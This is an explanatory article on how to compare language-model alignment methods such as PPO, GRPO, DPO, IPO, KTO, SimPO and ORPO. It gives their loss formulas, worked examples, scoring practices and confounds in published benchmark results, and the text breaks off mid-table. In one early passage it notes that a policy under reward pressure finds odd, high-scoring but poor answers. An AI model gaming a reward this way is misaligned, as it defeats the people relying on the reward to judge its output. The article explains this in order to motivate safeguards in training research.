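# How to Compare Alignment Methods for Language Models Across Datasets and on Factual Accuracy

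## The alignment methods and how they are usually scored

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which gives it grammar, a stock of facts and some ability to reason, but not the habit of answering questions well or refusing dangerous ones. Alignment methods instil such habits by training the model to favour outputs that people prefer or that satisfy a rule. The standard method since OpenAI's InstructGPT work of 2022 has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many alternatives have followed, most of them attempts to get the same result with simpler procedures, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026) complain of an "embarrassment of riches" in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. Eight methods often appear in comparisons: SFT, PPO, GRPO, DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO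 and ORPO.

"Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. For all eight methods, π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a longer answer usually has a lower log-probability. All logarithms are natural.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write or select good answers and the model trains to imitate them. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is

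$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

SFT needs no comparisons and no second model, and it usually comes before the other methods. Its weakness is that the formula has no term for bad answers. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, showed the consequence by fine-tuning a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogues from the AI company Anthropic. The probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers rose, and that of the rejected answers was sometimes higher than that of the preferred answers.

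Preference pairs address this. A pair is a prompt x with two answers, y_w (the winner) and y_l (the loser), and a record that a person or another model preferred the winner. To turn such records into a training signal, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

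$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO uses this property. The model assumes that preferences are roughly transitive, but Raheja and Pochhi point out that people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

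In RLHF, the next step is to fit a reward model to the pairs. The usual way, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), is to take the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the model to minimise −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

### Optimising an explicit reward: PPO and GRPO

With a reward in hand, one could simply train the policy to score as high as possible. That goes wrong, because a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it trained on, and a policy under pressure will find odd answers that score well and read badly. It can also collapse into giving one high-scoring answer over and over. So the objective includes a penalty for drifting:

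$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model (normally the SFT model). The KL divergence is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over answers that the current policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The constant β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a large β keeps the model close to π_ref.

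Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017, is the classic way to pursue this objective. Training runs in a loop. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty from the scores. Another network, the value model, predicts how much reward to expect, and the surplus over that prediction is the advantage, Â. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, in limited steps. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, write the quantity to maximise as

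$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(c\,\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(c,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)\big], \qquad c = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}},$$

where π_old is the policy as it stood when it generated the batch. Say ε is 0.2 and a good token has already become 1.3 times as probable. The clipped term counts it as 1.2, and pushing further earns nothing. Clipping limits each update, measured from the last snapshot, whereas the KL penalty limits total drift from the reference policy.

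PPO takes a lot of compute and memory because it uses the policy, the reference policy, the value model and the reward model at once, and must generate new text throughout training.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value model, which is often as large as the policy. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in its DeepSeekMath project, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), and trained its DeepSeek-V3 model with it. For each prompt the policy generates a group of G answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the group, in the form that *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) gives:

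$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose two of eight answers to a maths problem are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the rest of the objective as PPO's clipped term minus β times the KL divergence. The KL penalty is therefore part of the loss, whereas PPO usually includes it in the reward.

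If all eight answers to a prompt are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes only the KL term to the GRPO loss. Prompts that are far too easy or far too hard for the model are therefore wasted, so the composition of the training set matters. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a workaround that keeps a buffer of answers with non-zero advantages and updates the model only when the buffer is full.

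GRPO often takes its reward from a rule, such as a check of the final number. It is still a reward-based method in that case, even though it uses no reward model or human preferences.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same KL-regularised objective and does some algebra on it. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the objective has a known form:

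$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference policy's probabilities, scales up the answers with high reward, and divides by Z(x) so that everything adds to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is hopeless to compute. But the equation can be solved for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

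$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. That formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels. What remains is the probability of a preference written entirely in terms of two policies. Replace the ideal policy π* with the one in training, and fit it to the recorded preferences by maximum likelihood. Let ρ be an answer's log-ratio, log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), with ρ_w for the winner and ρ_l for the loser. The DPO loss is then

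$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big).$$

DPO needs preference pairs and a reference policy. It needs no reward model, no value model and no text generation during training.

For example, suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The model then gives the preferred answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference policy does, and the rejected answer about a twentieth. Multiplying the log-ratios by β gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. Before training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero. The loss is then log 2, or about 0.69, which means training has lowered the loss on this pair.

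Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, though, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between them. In that case, the preferred answer has become *less* likely than it was at the start.

The algebra proves that DPO and RLHF share an optimum, but not that they produce the same model. PPO learns on-policy from answers the model has just generated, while DPO learns offline from a fixed set. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO's limit on drift holds at the optimal solution but does not constrain the training steps leading to it.

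### Four variations: IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is a response to overfitting. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider an answer that wins every recorded comparison with its rival. Under Bradley-Terry, a 100% win rate requires an infinite reward gap, so the DPO optimum gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Any pair with only one label has a recorded win rate of 100% for one of the answers, even if people's preferences are split 80% to 20%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF suffers less because reward models underfit in practice and never reach infinite values.

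Their remedy is to aim for a finite gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\rho_w - \rho_l - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

Like DPO, IPO needs preference pairs and a reference policy, and its τ has the same role as DPO's β. With τ at 0.1, the target gap is 5. The pair in the worked example has a gap of 2 − (−3) = 5, so its IPO loss is zero and IPO would not push the two answers further apart, while DPO would. The supporting experiments were very small, with choices among three or four abstract actions and no language model. In the three-action tests DPO, unlike IPO, ignored the reference policy at every setting of τ.

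The scale of this loss also varies between papers. Raheja and Pochhi's version multiplies the gap by β and sets the target at 1, so a β of 0.1 implies a target gap of 10, twice that of the original loss. "IPO with β = 0.1" can therefore refer to different training runs in different papers.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) changes the data. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built it on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. It needs only single answers marked good or bad, plus a reference policy. With ρ again standing for the answer's log-ratio, the loss is

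$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is bad.} \end{cases}$$

The reference point z₀ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the two models, and the weights λ_D and λ_U balance good and bad examples. When there is one good answer for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a λ_D of 10 to 15 and a λ_U of 1. Because the curve flattens at both ends, examples that are very easy or very hard for the model have little effect on KTO training. This is useful if the hard examples are mislabelled, but harmful if they are worth learning.

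Researchers can use KTO on preference data by splitting n pairs into 2n answers, each marked good or bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this when training Llama-7B, and KTO still beat DPO on their test after they discarded up to 90% of the good answers.

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) removes the reference policy. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward, on the grounds that this is close to what guides the model when it generates text, and require the winner to lead by a margin γ:

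$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. It needs pairs and nothing else. If the preferred answer averages −0.8 per token and the rejected one −1.2, then with β at 2 and γ at 0.5 the bracket comes to 0.3 and the loss to about 0.55. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2 and 2.5. That looks wildly different from DPO's 0.1, but SimPO's β multiplies a per-token average and DPO's a sum over the whole answer, so the two numbers have nothing to do with each other. Without a KL term, SimPO relies on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the model from drifting, and Meng and colleagues report that drift stayed low in their runs.

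Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) removes the reference policy and the separate SFT stage as well. Its loss is the SFT loss on the preferred answer plus a small penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds} = \frac{P}{1-P},$$

where P is the exponential of the average log-probability per token. On the SimPO example's two answers, with λ at 0.1, the SFT part is 0.80 and the penalty about 0.04. Most of ORPO is ordinary imitation, with a nudge away from the loser. The single stage is not essential to it: Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, moved the SFT part into a stage of its own and added a β to the remainder, in order to put ORPO on the same footing as the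 others.

| Method | What it learns from | Reference policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Example answers | No | None |
| PPO | Its own answers, usually scored by a reward model | Yes | Explicit |
| GRPO | Groups of its own answers, scored by a reward model or a rule | Yes | Explicit |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Yes | Implicit |
| IPO | Preference pairs | Yes | Implicit |
| KTO | Single answers marked good or bad | Yes | Implicit |
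| SimPO | Preference pairs | No | Implicit |
| ORPO | Preference pairs | No | An odds ratio in its place |

### "Preference-based" and "reward-free"

Papers often label these methods "preference-based" or "reward-free", but a method can be both. A preference-based method learns from people's choices between answers, and a reward-free method has no separate reward model. DPO fits both descriptions. PPO with a reward model trained on preference pairs is preference-based and reward-based. GRPO with an answer-checking rule is reward-based and uses no preferences. A study that compares "preference-based methods" with "reward-free methods" has therefore not defined a comparison.

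A method called "reward-free" can still use a reward. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (Sivapiran and Uddin, 2026) separates RLHF from DPO, KTO and ORPO, which is a sensible division by how the methods work. But the DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", and the log-ratio in DPO's loss is that reward. Liu and colleagues also use "reward-free" in the subtitle of a paper whose equations define an implicit reward.

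Method names can mislead too. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a variant called "PPO (offline)" on a fixed dataset, giving every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. It used no reward model and generated no text during training. It matched DPO on every model they tried except the largest, Llama-30B. We can therefore learn little from this result about PPO as most people run it.

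### The usual scores

The most common score is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a rival answer. The judge is now usually another language model, and such judges have biases, including one toward long answers. AlpacaEval 2, a popular test, has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo both to write the rival answers and to judge. It also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for answer length. In MT-Bench, a related test, the judge grades each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to a rival answer.

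A reward score is the average reward that a reward model, or a known scoring function, gives to the model's answers. Because a method can raise its reward by drifting from the reference policy, Rafailov and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence, which measures that drift. They trained models to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and over 22 runs DPO got more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence. The score also depends on which reward model is used. Hong and colleagues trained their PPO models with one reward model and assessed the results with a different, larger one, so PPO wasn't scored by the same reward model it was trained to optimise.

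Preference accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs that the trained model ranks in the same order as the label. It is quick to compute because nobody has to generate or judge any text. But "ranks" can mean two things, so two papers that report preference accuracy may have measured different things. One may compare the answers' implicit rewards, while the other compares how likely the model is to produce each answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows how the two measures can disagree under IPO. Suppose the reference policy's log-probability is 6 higher for the rejected answer, and the target gap is 5. A model that hits the target exactly still favours the rejected answer by 1. Meng and colleagues found much the same with DPO. When answers were ranked by average log-probability per token, only about half of the *training* pairs were in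 the right order.

Task accuracy is the share of problems the model gets right on benchmarks with checkable answers, such as programming tests or GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. To score factual accuracy in longer answers, evaluators split each answer into separate claims and check each one.

### Why published numbers do not line up

Three papers report very different win rates for DPO, but they trained different models and compared them with different opponents. Rafailov and colleagues got about 61% when they trained GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts and compared it with human-written summaries. Meng and colleagues got 12.5% when they trained Mistral-7B on general instructions and compared it with GPT-4 Turbo. Hong and colleagues got 0.78% when they trained the much smaller Phi-2 and compared it with GPT-4. All of these models are now outdated, and the numbers are useful mainly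 for showing how much a score depends on factors other than the method.

| Study | Models trained | Preference data | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-2-large, GPT-J, Pythia-2.8B | Film reviews, Reddit summaries, Anthropic dialogues | Reward against KL; win rate over the dataset's own answers |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Pythia, Llama, Mistral-7B and others | Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant, SHP, UltraFeedback | Win rate over the SFT target answers; task accuracy |
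| Hong and colleagues | OPT, Phi-2, Llama-2, Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback | Win rate by reward model; AlpacaEval; MT-Bench |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2, GPT-2-medium, Llama-3.2 1B | HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Orca | Preference accuracy; KL growth |

Two papers can use similar set-ups and still rank the methods differently. Ethayarajh and colleagues and Meng and colleagues both ran DPO, KTO and ORPO on UltraFeedback, starting from Mistral-7B models fine-tuned with the same recipe as the open model Zephyr. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO did far better than the others on GSM8K, scoring 53.5% against 40.0% for DPO and 36.5% for ORPO. Meng and colleagues found that KTO did worst on AlpacaEval 2, with a length-controlled win rate of 13.1% against 15.1% for DPO and 14.7%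 for ORPO. KTO may be better for maths and worse for chat, or one team may have tuned it better than the other did. We cannot tell which from these results, because the papers differ in both the benchmark and the training settings.

Differences in settings may explain some of the advantages reported in earlier papers. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained DPO and competing methods in the same pipeline and tuned each one, many of those advantages disappeared, and every method did about as well as DPO or worse.

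## What is being compared and what must be held the same

"SimPO beats DPO" can mean that SimPO's loss function is better, that the training recipe around it is better, or that one finished model is better than another. These claims need different controls, and researchers can easily test one and report another.

To test a loss claim, a researcher changes only the loss formula, so that any difference in the results must come from the formula. A recipe claim is about the combination of the loss, the data source, the SFT stage, the number of passes over the data and, for PPO or GRPO, the reward model. These parts can differ between recipes, but the recipes should start from the same base model and have the same resources. A model claim is about a finished product, so only the test has to be the same.

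A claim that one model is better than another can be useful without showing which alignment method is better. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares its best PPO model with Meta's Llama 2 Chat 13B. Both started from Llama 2 13B and went through SFT and then PPO. The paper's model averaged 62.8 over six categories of test, against 57.7 for Llama 2 Chat. It scored far higher on reasoning (53.9 against 24.7) but lower on truthfulness (72.3 against 88.0). These scores would help someone choose between the two models, but the algorithm can't explain the differences because both used PPO.

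Some studies of "alignment techniques" compare finished models rather than the techniques themselves. Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, tested mostly ready-made models: Llama, Mistral and IBM's Granite, in base and instruction-tuned versions, plus small "aligner" models that rewrite another model's answers. In one test, each model judged whether an answer was harmful. The instruction-tuned Granite did far better than the instruction-tuned Mistral, but the two differ in base model, data and training. The test also varied slightly between models. Two of the aligners did not give yes-or-no answers, so Azmat and colleagues counted an answer as "judged safe" if the aligner returned it almost unchanged.

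### What to fix for each claim

| | Loss claim | Recipe claim | Model claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Same | Same | Free |
| SFT checkpoint | Same | Part of the recipe | Free |
| Training prompts | Same | Same pool open to both | Free |
| Preference data | Same pairs | Same labels or labelling budget | Free |
| Training compute | Same examples and updates | Same budget, or both costs reported | Free |
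| Training code | One codebase | Free, but published | Free |
| Decoding settings | Same | Same | Same, or each developer's recommended settings |
| Test prompts and judge | Same | Same | Same |

Both sides of a loss or recipe claim also need equal tuning effort, which is a subject of its own.

DPO, IPO and KTO normally use the SFT checkpoint both as the starting point for training and as the reference policy in the loss. Two DPO runs from different checkpoints therefore minimise different losses, even on identical data.

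A comparison should hold constant both the preference dataset and the way pairs are built from it. UltraFeedback, for example, stores several scores for each answer, and researchers can build pairs from the overall score or from the average of the scores for separate qualities such as helpfulness. Ivison and colleagues tried both with DPO and got averages of 60.3 and 61.0. The 0.7-point difference equals the average advantage they found for PPO over DPO.

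Compute is hard to match across methods. Ivison and colleagues took about three days to train a 13B model with PPO on UltraFeedback, after roughly ten hours training the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. These times are only a rough guide because they used computing pods of two sizes. They did not try to equalise compute. This is barely a problem among offline losses, because the same number of examples and updates takes about the same compute, though SimPO and ORPO need less because they have no reference policy.

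Differences in code are easy to overlook. Ivison and colleagues compared their own PPO implementation with four others on eight design choices, such as how to initialise the value model and whether to normalise the rewards. All five matched on only one. Such choices can change the scores. Raising the number of prompts per batch from 64 to 512 cut their training time from 60 hours to 12, but also lowered the average score from 61.7 to 61.1. The set-up that scored 61.7 here averages 62.2 in their main results, and they don't explain the difference. If that 0.5-point difference is chance variation between runs, it is not much smaller than PPO's average advantage over DPO.

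Hyperparameter names in code can also be misleading. Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that some codebases use "beta" for ORPO's λ, but λ weights ORPO's preference term and has a different function from DPO's β.

Decoding settings are the rules for turning a model's probabilities into text. They include the temperature (how much randomness to allow) and the maximum length. A tight length limit hurts whichever method produces longer answers, because it cuts more of them off. Alignment methods may also concentrate a model's probabilities to different degrees, so the same temperature can suit one method better than another. It is best to fix the settings before seeing any results and, if there is money for it, to repeat the test at a second temperature.

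### Why PPO and DPO part in practice

PPO and DPO share an optimum if they use the same preference data, the data cover enough of the possible answers, and the policy network can represent the optimum. The data must be the same because different preferences imply different rewards. The other two conditions fail in almost every real training run.

Take a prompt with only three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The dataset compares A with B many times and never includes C. Suppose the preferences and the choice of β imply that A should be four times as probable as B. Here are two policies that satisfy this:

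| | A | B | C | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Policy 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 1.17 |

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of A and B, which is the same for both policies. They therefore have the same loss, even though Policy 2 gives answer C, which nobody has judged, 90% of the time. PPO would treat them very differently because the model would generate C during training, the reward model would score it, and the KL penalty would be nearly eight times as large for Policy 2 as for Policy 1. But if the reward model wrongly gives C a high score, PPO will still move towards C, and the penalty will only limit how far.

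"Enough coverage" has a formal meaning. Let μ be the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset. Raheja and Pochhi define global coverage as the requirement that, for some constant C and every policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right] \le C.$$

Global coverage is a very strong condition. Consider a policy that always gives one particular answer. Its expectation is 1/μ for that answer, so μ must be at least 1/C. The condition applies to every policy, so μ must be at least 1/C for every possible answer, which means there can be at most C answers. The number of possible paragraphs is astronomical, so C must be too, and the bound is then too loose to be useful. Partial coverage requires the same inequality only for the optimal policy. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need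 global coverage to guarantee reaching the optimum, while online methods such as PPO need only partial coverage. This worst-case result explains how DPO can go wrong on narrow data, but it doesn't imply that DPO will go wrong on any given dataset.

The last condition is that some setting of the policy network can match any reward. DPO's derivation assumes this when it writes the reward as a log-ratio of two policies. Real networks can't match every reward, and training stops before they reach their best fit. The methods then produce different compromises, because DPO fits the stored pairs as well as it can on average, while PPO trains for high reward on the answers that the model currently gives. When Ivison and colleagues used a 70B reward model to train a 13B policy, the smaller network may not have been able to represent what the larger one had learned.

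Lee and Ye (2025), in *PCPO*, credit Xu and colleagues with showing that the best policy DPO can reach is at most as good as the best from policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO. But this theoretical limit does not predict which method will do better with a given dataset, reward model and budget.

### Making reward-based and reward-free methods comparable

Comparing PPO with ordinary DPO cannot isolate the effect of the loss function. PPO also uses new answers generated during training and a reward model, which may have learned from preference data that DPO never had. Excluding them puts PPO at a disadvantage, but including them may favour it. No setting is neutral, so researchers have to choose a design that fits the claim they want to test.

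One design gives DPO and PPO the same labels. The reward model trains only on the pairs that DPO trains on, and PPO draws its prompts from the same dataset. PPO still generates new answers, but no person or outside model labels them. This tests which method performs better with a fixed set of labels when compute is not limited. It is probably the best default, because labels are often the scarce resource. However, it prevents PPO from using a better reward model or extra unlabelled prompts, which is one of the main reasons to choose PPO.

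A more permissive design lets each method use whatever its recipe allows. Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13B reward model with a 70B one trained on the same preference data. The final model's average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 53% to 58%. Training with PPO on prompts from GSM8K's own training set, with a 70B reward model, brought the score to 62%, compared with 46% before preference training. DPO cannot use prompts that lack labelled answers.

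More preference data for the reward model did not improve the policy, however. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13B reward model on about 260,000 pairs from six datasets instead of 61,000 from UltraFeedback. Its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it averaged 61.6, slightly worse than before. A comparison is still unequal when one method gets more data, but the extra data doesn't always help that method.

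DPO can also use the extra resources. In iterative DPO, the current model generates new answers, a labeller such as the reward model ranks them, DPO trains on the resulting pairs, and the cycle repeats. If PPO uses the same reward model, both methods learn from fresh answers with the same source of feedback. This comes as close as possible to testing whether a difference between PPO and DPO is due to their losses. However, the result no longer applies to ordinary DPO, which people often choose because it needs no reward model and no generation.

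The opposite approach, making PPO learn from a fixed dataset, is less useful because it equalises the data by removing the main thing that distinguishes PPO. The "PPO (offline)" variant that Ethayarajh and colleagues tested has this problem.

For tasks with checkable answers, a rule-based checker can replace the reward model. The same checker can supply rewards for GRPO and sort answers into right and wrong to make pairs for DPO. Neither method then has an advantage in preference data, although GRPO still learns from new answers generated during training. The results of this comparison apply only to tasks that have a checker, which excludes most conversation.

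Researchers who train image generators face the same choice. Lee and Ye's method learns online from a reward model. To compare it with DPO, they switched from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 1.5, the base model used in other DPO work. They took their prompts from the Pick-a-Pic dataset and their reward from PickScore, a scoring model released with that dataset. The methods therefore start from the same base model but get their training images differently. Lee and Ye's method generated 512 new images in every iteration, whereas standard DPO uses stored comparisons.

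If the budget allows, adding the advantages one at a time is the most informative approach. The results from Ivison and colleagues can be read this way. DPO averaged 61.0, and PPO with the same labels averaged 62.2. A larger reward model raised PPO's average to 62.8, and adding unlabelled maths and coding prompts then lowered it to 62.4. A reader who thinks the larger reward model is unfair can compare DPO's 61.0 with PPO's 62.2.

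### PPO against DPO in 2024

As Ivison and colleagues summarize it, the 2024 paper *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* by Xu and colleagues found that DPO did poorly when the preference data differed from what the starting model would write. PPO did better in those cases and overall on tests of safety and programming. So did a partly online version of DPO, which suggests that at least some of PPO's advantage comes from using answers generated during training. Ivison and colleagues also say that the study focused on the details that make PPO work well and did not examine the effect of different reward models.

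Ivison and colleagues' own study was broader. They started from TÜLU 2 13B, an open SFT model based on Llama 2, and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. They first trained it with DPO on 14 preference datasets. The averages ran from 51.5 with one collection of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. The model had scored 56.8 before any preference training, so two of the datasets left it clearly worse off. They then ran both PPO and DPO on five datasets, with the same labels for each method:

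| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO scored higher every time, by 0.7 points on average. This average isn't directly comparable to the 9.5-point range across the 14 datasets, which is a gap between extremes. The five datasets in the table allow a fairer comparison. Among these, changing the dataset moved the average score by up to 6.3 points under either method, while changing the method moved it by at most 1.2. The choice of data therefore mattered about five times as much, although the worst dataset was also a third of the size of the others.

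Some large differences don't show up in the averages. PPO was 2.9 points better than DPO on coding and 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. On safety it was 2.3 points better on average, but that gap came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets the safety scores differed by less than a point, and DPO was ahead on three of them. It is therefore more accurate to say that PPO did less damage when the training data encouraged unsafe answers than to say that PPO is safer in general.

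These results come from one model family that is now several generations old, and each cell in the table is a single figure with no measure of variation between runs. The difference on UltraFeedback may well be real, but a gap of 0.1 on HH-RLHF is not evidence that one method is better than another.

### Eight offline losses in one pipeline

Gorbatovski and colleagues (ICML 2026) compared only offline methods, which train on fixed preference pairs instead of newly generated answers. This makes their study a much cleaner test of whether one loss function works better than another.

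The study classified eight losses by the score they give each answer and by how they use those scores. The score is either the log-ratio to the reference policy, as in DPO, or the log-odds, as in ORPO. A pairwise loss, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO or ORPO, depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. A pointwise loss pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately. The pointwise losses in the study were APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, all published in 2024 or 2025.

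ORPO and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) did not fit the common pipeline. Their designers combined SFT and preference training in one stage, and neither had a β. Gorbatovski and colleagues argued that the combination was unnecessary. Let P be an answer's length-normalised probability and o its log-odds, log(P/(1−P)). Since σ(o) = P, the preference part of ASFT is

$$-\log\sigma(o_w) - \log\sigma(-o_l) = -\log P_w - \log(1-P_l).$$

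The term −log P_w is an SFT loss averaged over tokens, and ORPO's preference part also contains it, so adding a separate SFT term makes the model imitate the preferred answer twice. For this reason, SFT was run first, and the model was then trained on the preference part alone. The log-odds of the preferred and rejected answers, o_w and o_l, were also multiplied by β, which for ORPO gives −log σ(β(o_w − o_l)). Setting β to 1 recovers the original preference term.

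They tested the conversion by training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, before any tuning of β:

| Training | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT and preference terms together, from the base model | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| SFT and preference terms together, from an SFT model | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| Preference term alone, from an SFT model | 24.1% | 16.4% |

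DPO got 23.4% in the same set-up, 8.6 points more than ORPO as published, which uses a single stage. With the stages separated, ORPO was 0.7 points ahead of DPO, which is less than one standard error. Both comparisons are legitimate. The first tests ORPO as a single-stage recipe, which did much worse than DPO here, and the second tests its loss function, which did as well as DPO's.

Tuning β then helped further. On the same kind of chat test, it added 3.5 points to ORPO and 8.3 to ASFT. On summaries of Reddit posts, with Llama 3.2 3B, it added 7.0 points to ORPO and 43.4 to ASFT. ASFT reached 87% on the summaries with a tuned β, and would have looked like a failure there without a β.

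The main comparison used the same two training stages for all eight methods and searched over β and learning rate for each one. The chat models used UltraChat for SFT and UltraFeedback for preferences. The maths models, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, trained on worked solutions. Their scores are average accuracy over six sets of problems with checkable answers. The table gives each method's best result, in per cent.

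| Method | Loss | Score | Summaries, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Maths, 7B | Maths, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | – | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | Ratio | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | Ratio | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
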